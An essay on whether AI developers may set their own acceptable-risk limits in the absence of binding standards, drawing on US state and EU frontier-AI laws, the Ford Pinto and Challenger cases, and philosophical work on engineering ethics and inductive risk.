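# When AI developers may act on their own risk judgements in the absence of binding safety standards

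## What is missing when AI has no binding safety standard?

Engineers in most mature industries work to safety limits that a public authority sets in advance. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, have few such limits. They test each new model for dangerous abilities, decide for themselves how much danger is too much, and then release the model, restrict it or keep it in-house. AI has made pressing an old question in engineering ethics, which is whether developers have a right, and sometimes a duty, to decide this themselves.

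Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced such a decision in late November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Many employees at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI already believed that releasing their companies' strongest internal models was no longer safe, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of this, writing that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of building a model. No American statute required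 the delay, and none sets a risk level at which Anthropic would have had to withhold the models.

### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case the models' skill at finding flaws in encryption. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk this way, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies. A serious hazard can carry a small risk, for instance if an attack needs computers that nobody owns.

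An acceptable risk is one that someone is justified in taking or imposing on others. People may put up with unacceptable risks because they have never heard of them or cannot escape them. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or of dangerous capability, at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. A binding safety standard is a limit or requirement that an outside body sets and can penalise a developer for breaching.

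Aircraft certification has all of these pieces. A manufacturer works out how an airliner's systems could fail and estimates the odds of each failure. American and European rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in their guidance as roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. A design that cannot meet the rules is not certified to carry passengers. The manufacturer's engineers do most of the estimating, but regulators set the limit that the estimates must meet.

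Arguments about AI often fail to separate the factual estimate of how large a risk is, which better evidence should improve, from the value judgement of whether that risk is acceptable. Suppose two engineers agree that releasing a model adds one chance in ten thousand of a major cyberattack over the next year. They may still disagree about releasing it, and more testing won't settle the disagreement if it arises because one of them cares more about the medical research the model would speed up, or because the other thinks the likely victims should have had a say.

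Employees who think a model is not safe to release may mean that harm is more likely than management believes, or that management has estimated the risk correctly but is too willing to accept it. These two judgements are not entirely separate, since somebody has to choose which harms to count and how cautious to be where the evidence is thin, and those choices bring values into the estimate. But the distinction matters for reading the law, because a legislature can require a company to estimate a risk while leaving it free to decide how to respond.

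When a company or an employee makes either judgement without public authority, it is a private risk judgement. Acting on it without the agreement of the people it affects or of others who could have taken the same step is unilateral action. An employee can refuse a task, resign or warn the authorities. A company controls what it trains and releases, and a group of companies can agree on common limits. All of them can go ahead despite a risk or hold back because of one, although an employee can rarely release a model alone. Anthropic's six-week delay was an example of holding back. Releasing the models despite its staff's doubts would also have been unilateral, because the public has not agreed to bear the risk of a release, just as would-be users have not agreed to wait.

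### What the law requires

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so its rules come from three states. These are *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation; the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff by two researchers at the AI evaluator METR, describes the European rules.

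| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Main sanction | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The developer |
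| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual audit of compliance | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The developer |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | External evaluation of most new models | Measures up to recall of the model | The developer, who must justify its criteria |

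California's law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no thresholds itself. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but the law doesn't make the release depend on those results. A developer could therefore report a serious risk and still release the model, provided its own framework allowed it.

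The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk leaves open how probable the harm must be. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The only guide to probability is the word "material", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

The definition may not cover the hazard that Anthropic found in November. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who used a model's discovery to break into a bank would be providing human intervention, so on a plain reading this risk falls outside the law. The European code is broader because, as Kodama and Chen note, it covers cyber offence in general.

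What does have teeth in SB 53 is the duty of a large developer to follow its own framework. Breaking it is a violation, so a private risk judgement acquires legal force once the company has published it. This is a real change from a voluntary promise, though a weaker one than it looks. The company may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises little also has little to breach, which gives its lawyers a reason to draft loosely. And the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in this group. (The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.)

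New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to National Law Review, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The bill set no numerical limit like the one for airliners, but it would have let the state tell a company that its risk was too high.

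The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the clause for this reason, complaining that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine which risks were unreasonable. The complaint has some force, since a developer would have had to guess which risks counted. But dropping the clause left that discretion with the developer rather than removing it.

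The clause banning unreasonable risk never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's law. The new duties do not include the ban, although summaries of the earlier bill, such as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still describe it.

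From 2027, the new article bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and a developer can file one without showing that its model is safe. The state office that administers the act may adopt rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. However, it would be hard to interpret the act as setting a risk limit, because the legislature had just removed one from it.

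California has a similar history. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts, and SB 53 followed. Legislators in both states considered a limit but ended up with a disclosure law.

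Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an annual independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, this audit sets it apart from the other two state laws. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. A company that strictly follows a lenient framework would probably pass.

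Industry had the opposite worry. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told a committee the bill would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. I think both complaints can be right, because an auditor with no outside measure of acceptable risk can either check the company against its own words or fall back on personal opinion.

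The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act places safety duties on companies with models on the European market that were trained with at least 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and it may face more requests for information.

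The European Commission's *AI Act Documents* commit signatories to writing down and justifying their criteria for accepting a risk. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must identify its risks, analyse each one, and determine whether the risks are acceptable. They must decide "whether or not to proceed" based on that determination. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

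This is the only one of the four regimes that treats acceptability as a separate step, and the developer still writes the test. Here, though, a regulator can challenge the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers are due to begin on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The power to order recalls could in practice work as a limit, but without a published figure, a company learns where the limit lies only when the regulator objects.

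### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

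This is a new promise for American companies that the Illinois audit does not cover. It is not clear what the auditor will measure the controls against, or what happens if the controls fail. Two weeks earlier, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour unless there are measurement standards and the company has a duty to fix what they find. The accord as reported includes no measurement standards and no duty to fix faults.

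Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact based on one principle, that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call at the end of November, according to VandeHei and Allen. A developer would not know from this principle alone what chance of losing control is too high.

The gap is therefore partial. Developers have binding procedures, but the American statutes contain no binding limit on risk, and the European rules come near one only through the regulator's power to intervene. Some developers want that to change. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei suggested on 30 November that the government should have authority to block training runs and releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can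 afford and start-ups cannot. The state acts leave developers' other legal duties in place, so a company whose model hurts people may still be liable for negligence, but a court would decide whether the company had been careful enough only after the harm had occurred.

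## Is it the engineer's job to decide how much risk is acceptable?

American carmakers in the early 1970s had some of the freedom that AI companies have now. No federal rule specified how well a fuel tank had to survive a rear-end collision, so each manufacturer decided for itself. Ford's decisions about its small car, the Pinto, led to deaths, lawsuits and a criminal trial. In his 1981 article *The Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations*, the philosopher Richard De George used the case to work out what engineers in large companies owe the public. He gave them less responsibility than many people expected. He argued that engineers must do competent work and pass on what they know about dangers, but that others should usually decide whether a risk is acceptable.

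De George was arguing against what he called "the myth of the engineer as moral hero". Other writers had begun to treat engineers who gave up their careers to expose a danger as role models. He thought it unreasonable to ask ordinary employees for such a sacrifice, and a sign of bad organisation if a product's safety depended on one.

### What happened with the Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes the design in detail, but the account is not neutral, because the judges had to read the evidence in favour of the burn victims who had won at trial. Ford was in a hurry, and its stylists fixed the car's shape before the engineers had done their usual preliminary work. That shape put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with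 only nine or ten inches of crumple space. Just ahead of the tank was a line of exposed bolt heads that could puncture it in a crash.

Ford crash-tested prototypes and finished cars, partly to see whether they would meet a rule that federal regulators had proposed but not adopted. The fuel tanks broke open at 21 miles per hour. The engineers also tested fixes that worked, such as a rubber bladder inside the tank, a stronger rear structure and a tank above the axle. The court listed individual changes costing between $1.80 and $9.95 a car. A $15.30 package would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The engineers passed the crash results and signed off their parts of the design to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs, and so on up to Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the project.

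In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car ran into it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

De George wrote about a different crash, in August 1978, when a van hit a 1973 Pinto on an Indiana highway and three young women died in the fire. The local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, which meant proving that the company had consciously disregarded the harm it might cause and departed substantially from acceptable standards of conduct. The largest possible fine was $30,000. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

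Many retellings of the Ford Pinto case get parts of it wrong. The best-known mistake concerns a cost-benefit memo. A teaching text from AGSM, an Australian business school, gives the memo's arithmetic. Ford's analysts valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. They compared this with a cost of $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million. The text concludes that Ford decided on this basis not to modify the Pinto.

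*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, explains that Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators in 1973, when the Pinto was already on the road. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in cars that roll over, and it counted vehicles across the whole American industry. Its total of 12.5 million vehicles, including 1.5 million light trucks, is too large for the Pinto alone, since Ford sold about 3 million Pintos in a decade, according to Birsch's *Ford Pinto Case*.

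There is still evidence that Ford traded safety for money. According to the California Court of Appeal, managers at an April 1971 meeting discussed a report on how much the company would save by delaying even minimal fixes to its fuel systems. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead because of the savings.

Ford also did not break a federal safety rule. Birsch explains that the first rear-impact rule applied to 1977 models, and Ford changed the car to meet it. Earlier Pintos would have failed, but the rule did not cover them. Regulators nonetheless declared their fuel systems defective in 1978, and Ford recalled them. Danley, in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), notes that it is not unusual for a product to satisfy every federal standard and still have a defect.

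The acquittal did not establish that the design was acceptable either. According to Birsch, Ford's lawyers persuaded the jury that the van was going too fast for the tank's weakness to explain the deaths. Danley adds that the legal issue was narrowly about the recall, although Ford's lawyer defended the whole car in case the jurors judged it anyway.

The Pinto was also less deadly than its reputation suggests. Danley reports figures collected by Schwartz that show 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million small cars overall. In another comparison, the Pinto's death rate from fires after rear-end collisions was about a fifth higher than that of similar cars. Schwartz warned against relying on that figure, partly because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back. The Pinto was probably an ordinary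 small car with one weakness that Ford knew about and could have fixed cheaply.

### De George's division of labour

No car is perfectly safe. Manufacturers could build much stronger ones, but they would be heavy and few people could afford them. "Safe" therefore has to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone has to choose the acceptable level.

De George argues that the state of the art in engineering sets a floor "below which no manufacturer should ethically go". The floor does not depend on the law, so Ford could not defend the Pinto merely by pointing out that it had met every federal rule. Above the floor, a company may trade safety off against price, weight and space, and may sell a cheap car that protects people less well than an expensive one.

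Epstein's *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980) defends this kind of trade more bluntly. Prosecutors complained that Ford had weighed money against lives. Epstein replied that American courts ask manufacturers to do this, and that the officials who write federal safety standards must do it too. In his view, Ford would have been criminally reckless only if its own people had believed the car was unreasonably dangerous and sold it anyway. Given Copp's testimony, he was too quick to conclude that nothing in the record suggested this. But he was right that a company does not act wrongly just by putting a price on safety, because the price exists whether or not the company writes it down.

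De George thinks the engineers' task is to supply the facts. They should do their work well, find out how the product fails, know when it falls below the minimum level of safety, and tell the managers who can act. An engineer can establish that a tank leaks at 21 miles per hour and that a protective shield costs $2.35. Whether buyers should pay for the shield is a value judgement. He thinks engineers are not to blame for decisions beyond their competence and control. He allows whistleblowing, meaning disclosure outside the normal chain of command, only under strict conditions.

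In practice, managers decide how much risk is acceptable. De George thought they should not decide alone, because the public should also have a say in the risks it lives with, and government can set minimum standards on its behalf. Buyers also need to be told about dangers they can't see, because a company that withholds them is deciding for its customers whether to accept the risk. Pinto buyers could see that the car was small and guess that it would do badly in a collision with a truck, but they could not see how easily the fuel tank would rupture.

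He also cared more about changing institutions than about making engineers braver. If a firm's deadlines and chain of command keep pushing engineers to act against their judgement, the firm needs better channels for warnings, and the law may need to put more pressure on executives. Professional societies can press for such changes in ways a single employee cannot.

It is hard to say where De George's floor lies. It must be something close to the safety that a competent manufacturer can achieve in that class of product at a bearable price. If it were the greatest safety that engineers know how to achieve, almost every cheap car would fall below it, and there would be nothing left to trade against cost. What a competent manufacturer can achieve, though, depends on which manufacturers one looks at. According to the California judges, European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put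 the fuel tank over the axle. Epstein reports that well over 90% of standard American cars had it in the same position as the Pinto. Harold MacDonald, Ford's chief engineer on the car, testified that the safest place was as far as possible from the passengers.

A minimum standard based on common practice also falls when a whole industry is careless. Danley records that one of the prosecution's experts in Indiana conceded that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those on three competing models, but added, "I would say they were all bad." On this evidence, the strongest charge against Ford is that it did not use remedies that had worked in its own tests of the Pinto, even though it knew their price was trivial.

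Another problem with handing the decision upwards is that there may be nobody there to make it. *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) draws on original documents and interviews with people involved to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the car was the routine product of separate departments. This conflicts with Copp's testimony, though both could be partly right. An engineer who reports a danger and returns to work is relying on someone further up to weigh it. If each manager treats the signature from below as proof that somebody has already done so, the engineers can meet all of De George's requirements without anyone having judged the risk.

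### Florman's case for law over conscience

Samuel Florman, an engineer and essayist, reached a similar view. He spent much of his career defending technology against its critics, according to the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front. In *Moral Blueprints*, a 1978 article for *Harper's*, he argued that public safety should depend on laws and regulations that engineers competently carry out, not on each engineer's conscience.

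Florman had good reason to hold this view, because engineers disagree about morals as much as anyone else does. If each one applied a personal standard, the safety of a bridge would depend on who happened to design it, and people who had never met the designer would live with the result. A legislature can at least hear from everyone affected and apply one rule to all manufacturers. Florman also thought that lawful clients have some claim to an engineer's help even when the engineer dislikes the project, much as defendants have a claim to a lawyer.

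Florman's argument is strongest where a law exists. Before 1977, an engineer at Ford who followed his advice and looked up the rule on rear impacts would have found none. The same is true today for an engineer at an AI company who looks for a risk limit in American statutes. Florman could answer that engineers should then press for a law, which is sensible, but getting one passed takes years, and the product ships in the meantime.

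Florman also accepted failure as a way to learn. "Over the long haul the improbable becomes the inevitable, and accidents will happen," he wrote, and he believed that engineers sometimes can't gain knowledge any other way. This approach has worked tolerably well for bridges and cars, where one collapse or crash harms a limited number of people and leads to a better rule. It is much less reassuring when the first serious failure could be very large.

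### What the professional codes add

Engineering societies settled on a larger role for engineers than De George did. Their older codes called for "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public. In the mid-1970s almost all of them adopted stronger wording, according to Weil's *Engineering Ethics* (2005). Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* quotes the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) version, under which engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

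In an old case before the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, one company had designed factory machinery and passed the plans to another company to build. The second company's engineers concluded that the machines could kill people nearby. The designers disagreed, and the engineers' own managers told them to proceed. The board advised the engineers to propose that independent experts settle the matter. Unless they became satisfied that the machines were safe, they should refuse to take any part in making them, even if they lost their jobs as a result.

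The board was applying clauses that the society has since rewritten, but the case concerns the central point of disagreement with De George. He would have had the engineers warn their managers and, in most cases, do nothing more. The board required them to act on their own judgement of what was safe enough, though the company could still have hired other people to build the machines. In an earlier case, the same board had told engineers not to question a business decision to make a lower-quality product, but still required them to point out safety hazards. So the society also accepted a division of labour, but it did not let managers overrule an engineer's refusal to work on something dangerous.

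Weil describes a reading of "paramount", from a textbook by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, on which engineers must first secure a threshold level of safety and may then balance safety against cost. This is more workable than always putting safety first, which would rule out building motorways. The threshold is close to De George's floor. The remaining disagreement is over who decides whether a product has fallen below it, and what an engineer should do when managers say that it hasn't.

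Computing has its own code, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, revised in 2018. Under the code, members should report signs of danger to their leaders and may need to blow the whistle if the leaders do nothing, though it also warns that careless reports do harm. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should keep reassessing them as people use it, or not deploy it. This rule would be demanding for frontier AI if applied strictly. But AI researchers don't need a licence to work, and most could ignore the code and lose at most their ACM membership, if they have one.

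### Alpern's duty of care

The philosopher Kenneth Alpern thought De George had asked too little of engineers. In *Moral Responsibility for Engineers* (1983), he started from a principle that applies to everyone, not from professional codes: people should take due care not to contribute to serious harm. The care they owe rises with the size of the harm and with what he called "the centrality of one's role" in producing it. A person who designs a fuel tank has a more central role in a fire than the person who paints the car. Alpern concluded that engineers must take more care than most people and accept larger sacrifices to avoid doing harm.

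*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a review of the dispute over De George, argued in reply that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a relevantly similar position. Alpern can agree, because his principle requires just as much care from an accountant who is equally central to the harm. This makes his view easier to apply to AI companies, where the person who runs a dangerous-capability test may have trained as a physicist or a biologist and belong to no engineering society.

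The more serious objection is that Alpern's duty can require heroism, which De George set out to avoid. Weil reports that specialists in the field accept that this is a problem and look for ways to support engineers so that doing the right thing does not require exceptional courage. The argument also has a gap, because taking great care is not the same as deciding the matter oneself. An engineer who is central to a project and unsure about its risks might show care by testing more thoroughly or asking for outside review before refusing to continue. Alpern shows that engineers cannot ignore what happens after they file a report, but not that their view of acceptable risk should prevail.

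### When only the engineers understand the danger

De George's scheme depends on the engineers' warning reaching managers in a form they understand. Cleveland State University notes that people who cross a bridge cannot check its structure, so they have to trust engineers who can. If the managers cannot check it either, they may overrule a warning without understanding it.

The usual example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching in near-freezing weather because the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints might fail. NASA objected. A senior Thiokol manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund approved the launch, a ring failed, and all seven astronauts died.

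*Design Culture and Acceptable Risk* (Naoe, 2008) draws on research by the sociologist Diane Vaughan to complicate this textbook account of honest engineers against reckless managers. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had known about damage to the rings for years and had come to regard it as an acceptable risk. The engineers who objected that night had only inconsistent, unpersuasive data, and many of the people who disagreed with them were also engineers.

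Naoe also points out a change in the burden of proof. NASA normally required Thiokol to show that a design was safe, but on the night before the launch it asked the objectors to show that the design was dangerous. There had been too few tests at low temperatures to show either, so this change probably affected the outcome more than anything the objectors said about rubber. A company can leave the final decision with its managers and still protect the public fairly well if they treat doubt about safety as a reason not to go ahead. Otherwise, reporting dangers to management achieves much less than De George's argument requires.

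None of this proves that engineers should decide alone. Naoe warns that it is a kind of paternalism for specialists to settle a design while consumers bear the costs. *Ethics, Risk Communication and the Culture of Engineering* (1993) argued that engineers' responsibility for safety extends to informing the public about technology and its consequences. This goes beyond De George's duty to inform management, but it still leaves others to judge what risk is acceptable.

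### Does the division of labour work for AI?

De George's scheme depends on a competent decision-maker above the engineer, a buyer who knows what the product can do, and an identifiable state of the art. All three were doubtful even in the Pinto case.

AI companies seem to have technically competent leaders. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024. Either of them would probably understand an alarming test result that a researcher brought to him. But Ford's senior people also knew cars, and MacDonald was an engineer himself. They approved the Pinto even though they understood the tests.

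De George separates the people who estimate a risk from those who decide whether to accept it. This gives some protection, because an engineer with no stake in sales can report bad news that a manager would rather not hear. The separation is weaker when an AI executive is also a researcher, who may have helped design the system, have a personal theory of how dangerous it is, and stand to gain a great deal from its release. Employees can still disagree, as many at Anthropic and OpenAI did in November, but the executive can overrule them on the science as well as the business. It therefore matters more that someone outside the company checks the estimate.

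There is still some reason to defer to the executives. A specialist in cyberattacks may know exactly what a model can do but very little about what rival companies are about to release or what the government has asked for in private. Those facts are relevant to whether a release is wise, but no one can work out from them how much risk strangers should have to bear.

The comparison with cars is weakest on the question of the informed buyer. Schlossberger (2013), in *The Right to an Unsafe Car?*, considers whether Ford could have announced the problem and sold a protective shield as an $11 option. The figure comes from the rollover memo, but his argument does not depend on it. Even using the highest estimate of burn deaths, which other writers think is too high, he puts the chance that a given Pinto would kill someone this way at less than one in 2,000. People often accept risks of that size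 to save money. He concludes that Ford should have fitted the shield anyway, because losing the chance to save $11 takes away very little of what matters in a person's freedom to choose.

Schlossberger considers only the dangers that a product poses to its buyer. This simplifies even the Pinto case, since Richard Grimshaw was a passenger who had not bought the car. It also leaves out nearly everyone exposed to the worst risks of frontier AI. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the bank's customers suffer whether or not they have ever used the model. Michael Davis, whose work Weil discusses, suggests that the "public" in the engineering codes means the people whose ignorance of a danger leaves them helpless against it. By that test, almost everyone is a member of the public in relation to an AI company, including most of its customers.

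Better disclosure would help, but it would not restore the buyer's choice. A Pinto driver who had learned about the tank could have sold the car, but someone who reads that an unreleased model has found a weakness in encryption can do almost nothing about it. Full disclosure can also make matters worse. Ford could have published its crash tests without making collisions more likely, whereas a detailed account of how to attack encryption would help attackers. An AI company may therefore have good reasons to withhold the facts the public would need to judge the risk.

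That leaves the state of the art, which carries over to AI in part. Companies can compare their safeguards, and if one has a cheap and effective way to stop a model from helping to make weapons, its rivals have little excuse for doing without it. Ford deserves the same criticism. Other dangers have no equivalent of a crash test. Engineers can drive a Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles per hour and look for leaking fuel, but they have no comparable way to find out how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to escape human control, because the tests they can safely run differ from the situation that worries them.

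Even a clear minimum safety standard would settle less for AI than for cars. De George could assume that a car built to the best ordinary standard was fit to sell. But the best available safeguards for a very capable model might still leave a risk that nobody should impose. In that case, a company could match its most careful competitor and still be wrong to release the model.

De George's advice to individual engineers holds up against most of these objections. AI companies need competent testing and candid reports as much as Ford did, and a researcher's skill at measuring a danger gives that researcher no special authority to accept it on behalf of other people. But the chief executive has no special authority to accept it for them either. Ford's managers could at least say that customers had chosen the car, even if they knew too little to choose well, but most of the people whom the heads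 of AI companies put at risk have made no such choice.

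## If nobody else has set a limit, must developers set their own?

A company that keeps releasing AI models can't consistently decline to set its own risk limit until a legislature acts, even on the grounds that the public should decide how much risk it bears. Every release exposes people to some amount of risk, and by going ahead the company treats that amount as low enough. A company could hold this view consistently if it stopped work while it waited.

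### The limit implied by every release

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this argument in terms borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They start from a risk tolerance, the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. Ideally, they would express it as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they would instead use the probability of a described event, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

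A tolerance is too abstract to guide daily work, so they tie it to two things a company can measure: how dangerous the model is (for instance, its score on a hacking test) and how well the safeguards work (for instance, the share of harmful requests they block). Once a company has fixed any two of tolerance, danger and safeguards, the third follows. In an invented example, a company estimates that a new model would enable forty serious cyberattacks a year without safeguards, and that its safeguards would stop 95% of them, leaving two. If the company releases the model, it has a tolerance of at least two attacks a year, even if nobody there has written the number down.

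The release shows only a lower bound on the company's risk tolerance, since the company might have accepted ten attacks. The inference also relies on the company's own estimate of the risk. If it never made one, we can infer only that it accepted a risk without knowing the size. That seems worse than having a tolerance that others think too high. So the argument rules out a company releasing models while staying neutral about risk, though it does not give a precise tolerance for every release.

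Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do for airliners. The one-in-a-billion limit for airliners amounts to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Until AI has a regulator that does this, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

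Comparing AI with other industries is hard because AI has no natural unit of exposure. Aviation has the flight hour, and each flight puts at most a few hundred passengers at risk. For AI, the unit could be a conversation, a model, or a year of use by everyone, and a limit of "one in a billion" would be strict or lax depending on which unit a company chose.

A company's lawyers may advise against writing a number down. Ford's memo about burn deaths did the company lasting damage, even though it was not about the Pinto's rear-end collisions. An AI company that published a tolerance of, say, one chance in 10,000 of mass casualties could expect lawyers to read it out in court. But a written limit is more useful than an implied one, because managers can set it before they know which product it will delay, and a researcher with a bad test result can point to it. Ford's engineers knew that the Pinto's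 tank broke open at 21 miles per hour, but they had no agreed limit that would have required anyone to stop.

### How much evidence of safety is enough?

A developer cannot avoid value judgements by releasing only models that its tests have shown to be safe and leaving debates about acceptable risk to others. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not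 set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability, given all the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let *R* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. The expected harm is *pR* from releasing and (1 − *p*)*D* from delaying, so releasing is better only if *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *R*). If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the company needs to be more than 99% sure that the model is safe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs to be more than 50% sure. The company can't determine by testing which ratio of harms is right.

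Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people act on them, much as engineers in De George's scheme supply the facts and managers decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of, say, 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and has had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. I don't think this fully answers Jeffrey, since a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is, which leaves much less room for values. But while the researcher who writes the report can leave the decision to others, the company still has to decide whether to release the model.

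Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she showed that these choices arise long before anyone draws a conclusion. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three groups of experts looked at the same slides of rat livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer than about needless regulation will tend to call those slides malignant.

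AI testers face similar choices. They have to decide whether a model's vague answer about growing a pathogen counts as real help. They also have to decide how many weeks to spend trying to get a better answer before concluding that the model can't give one, and the model looks safer if they stop early.

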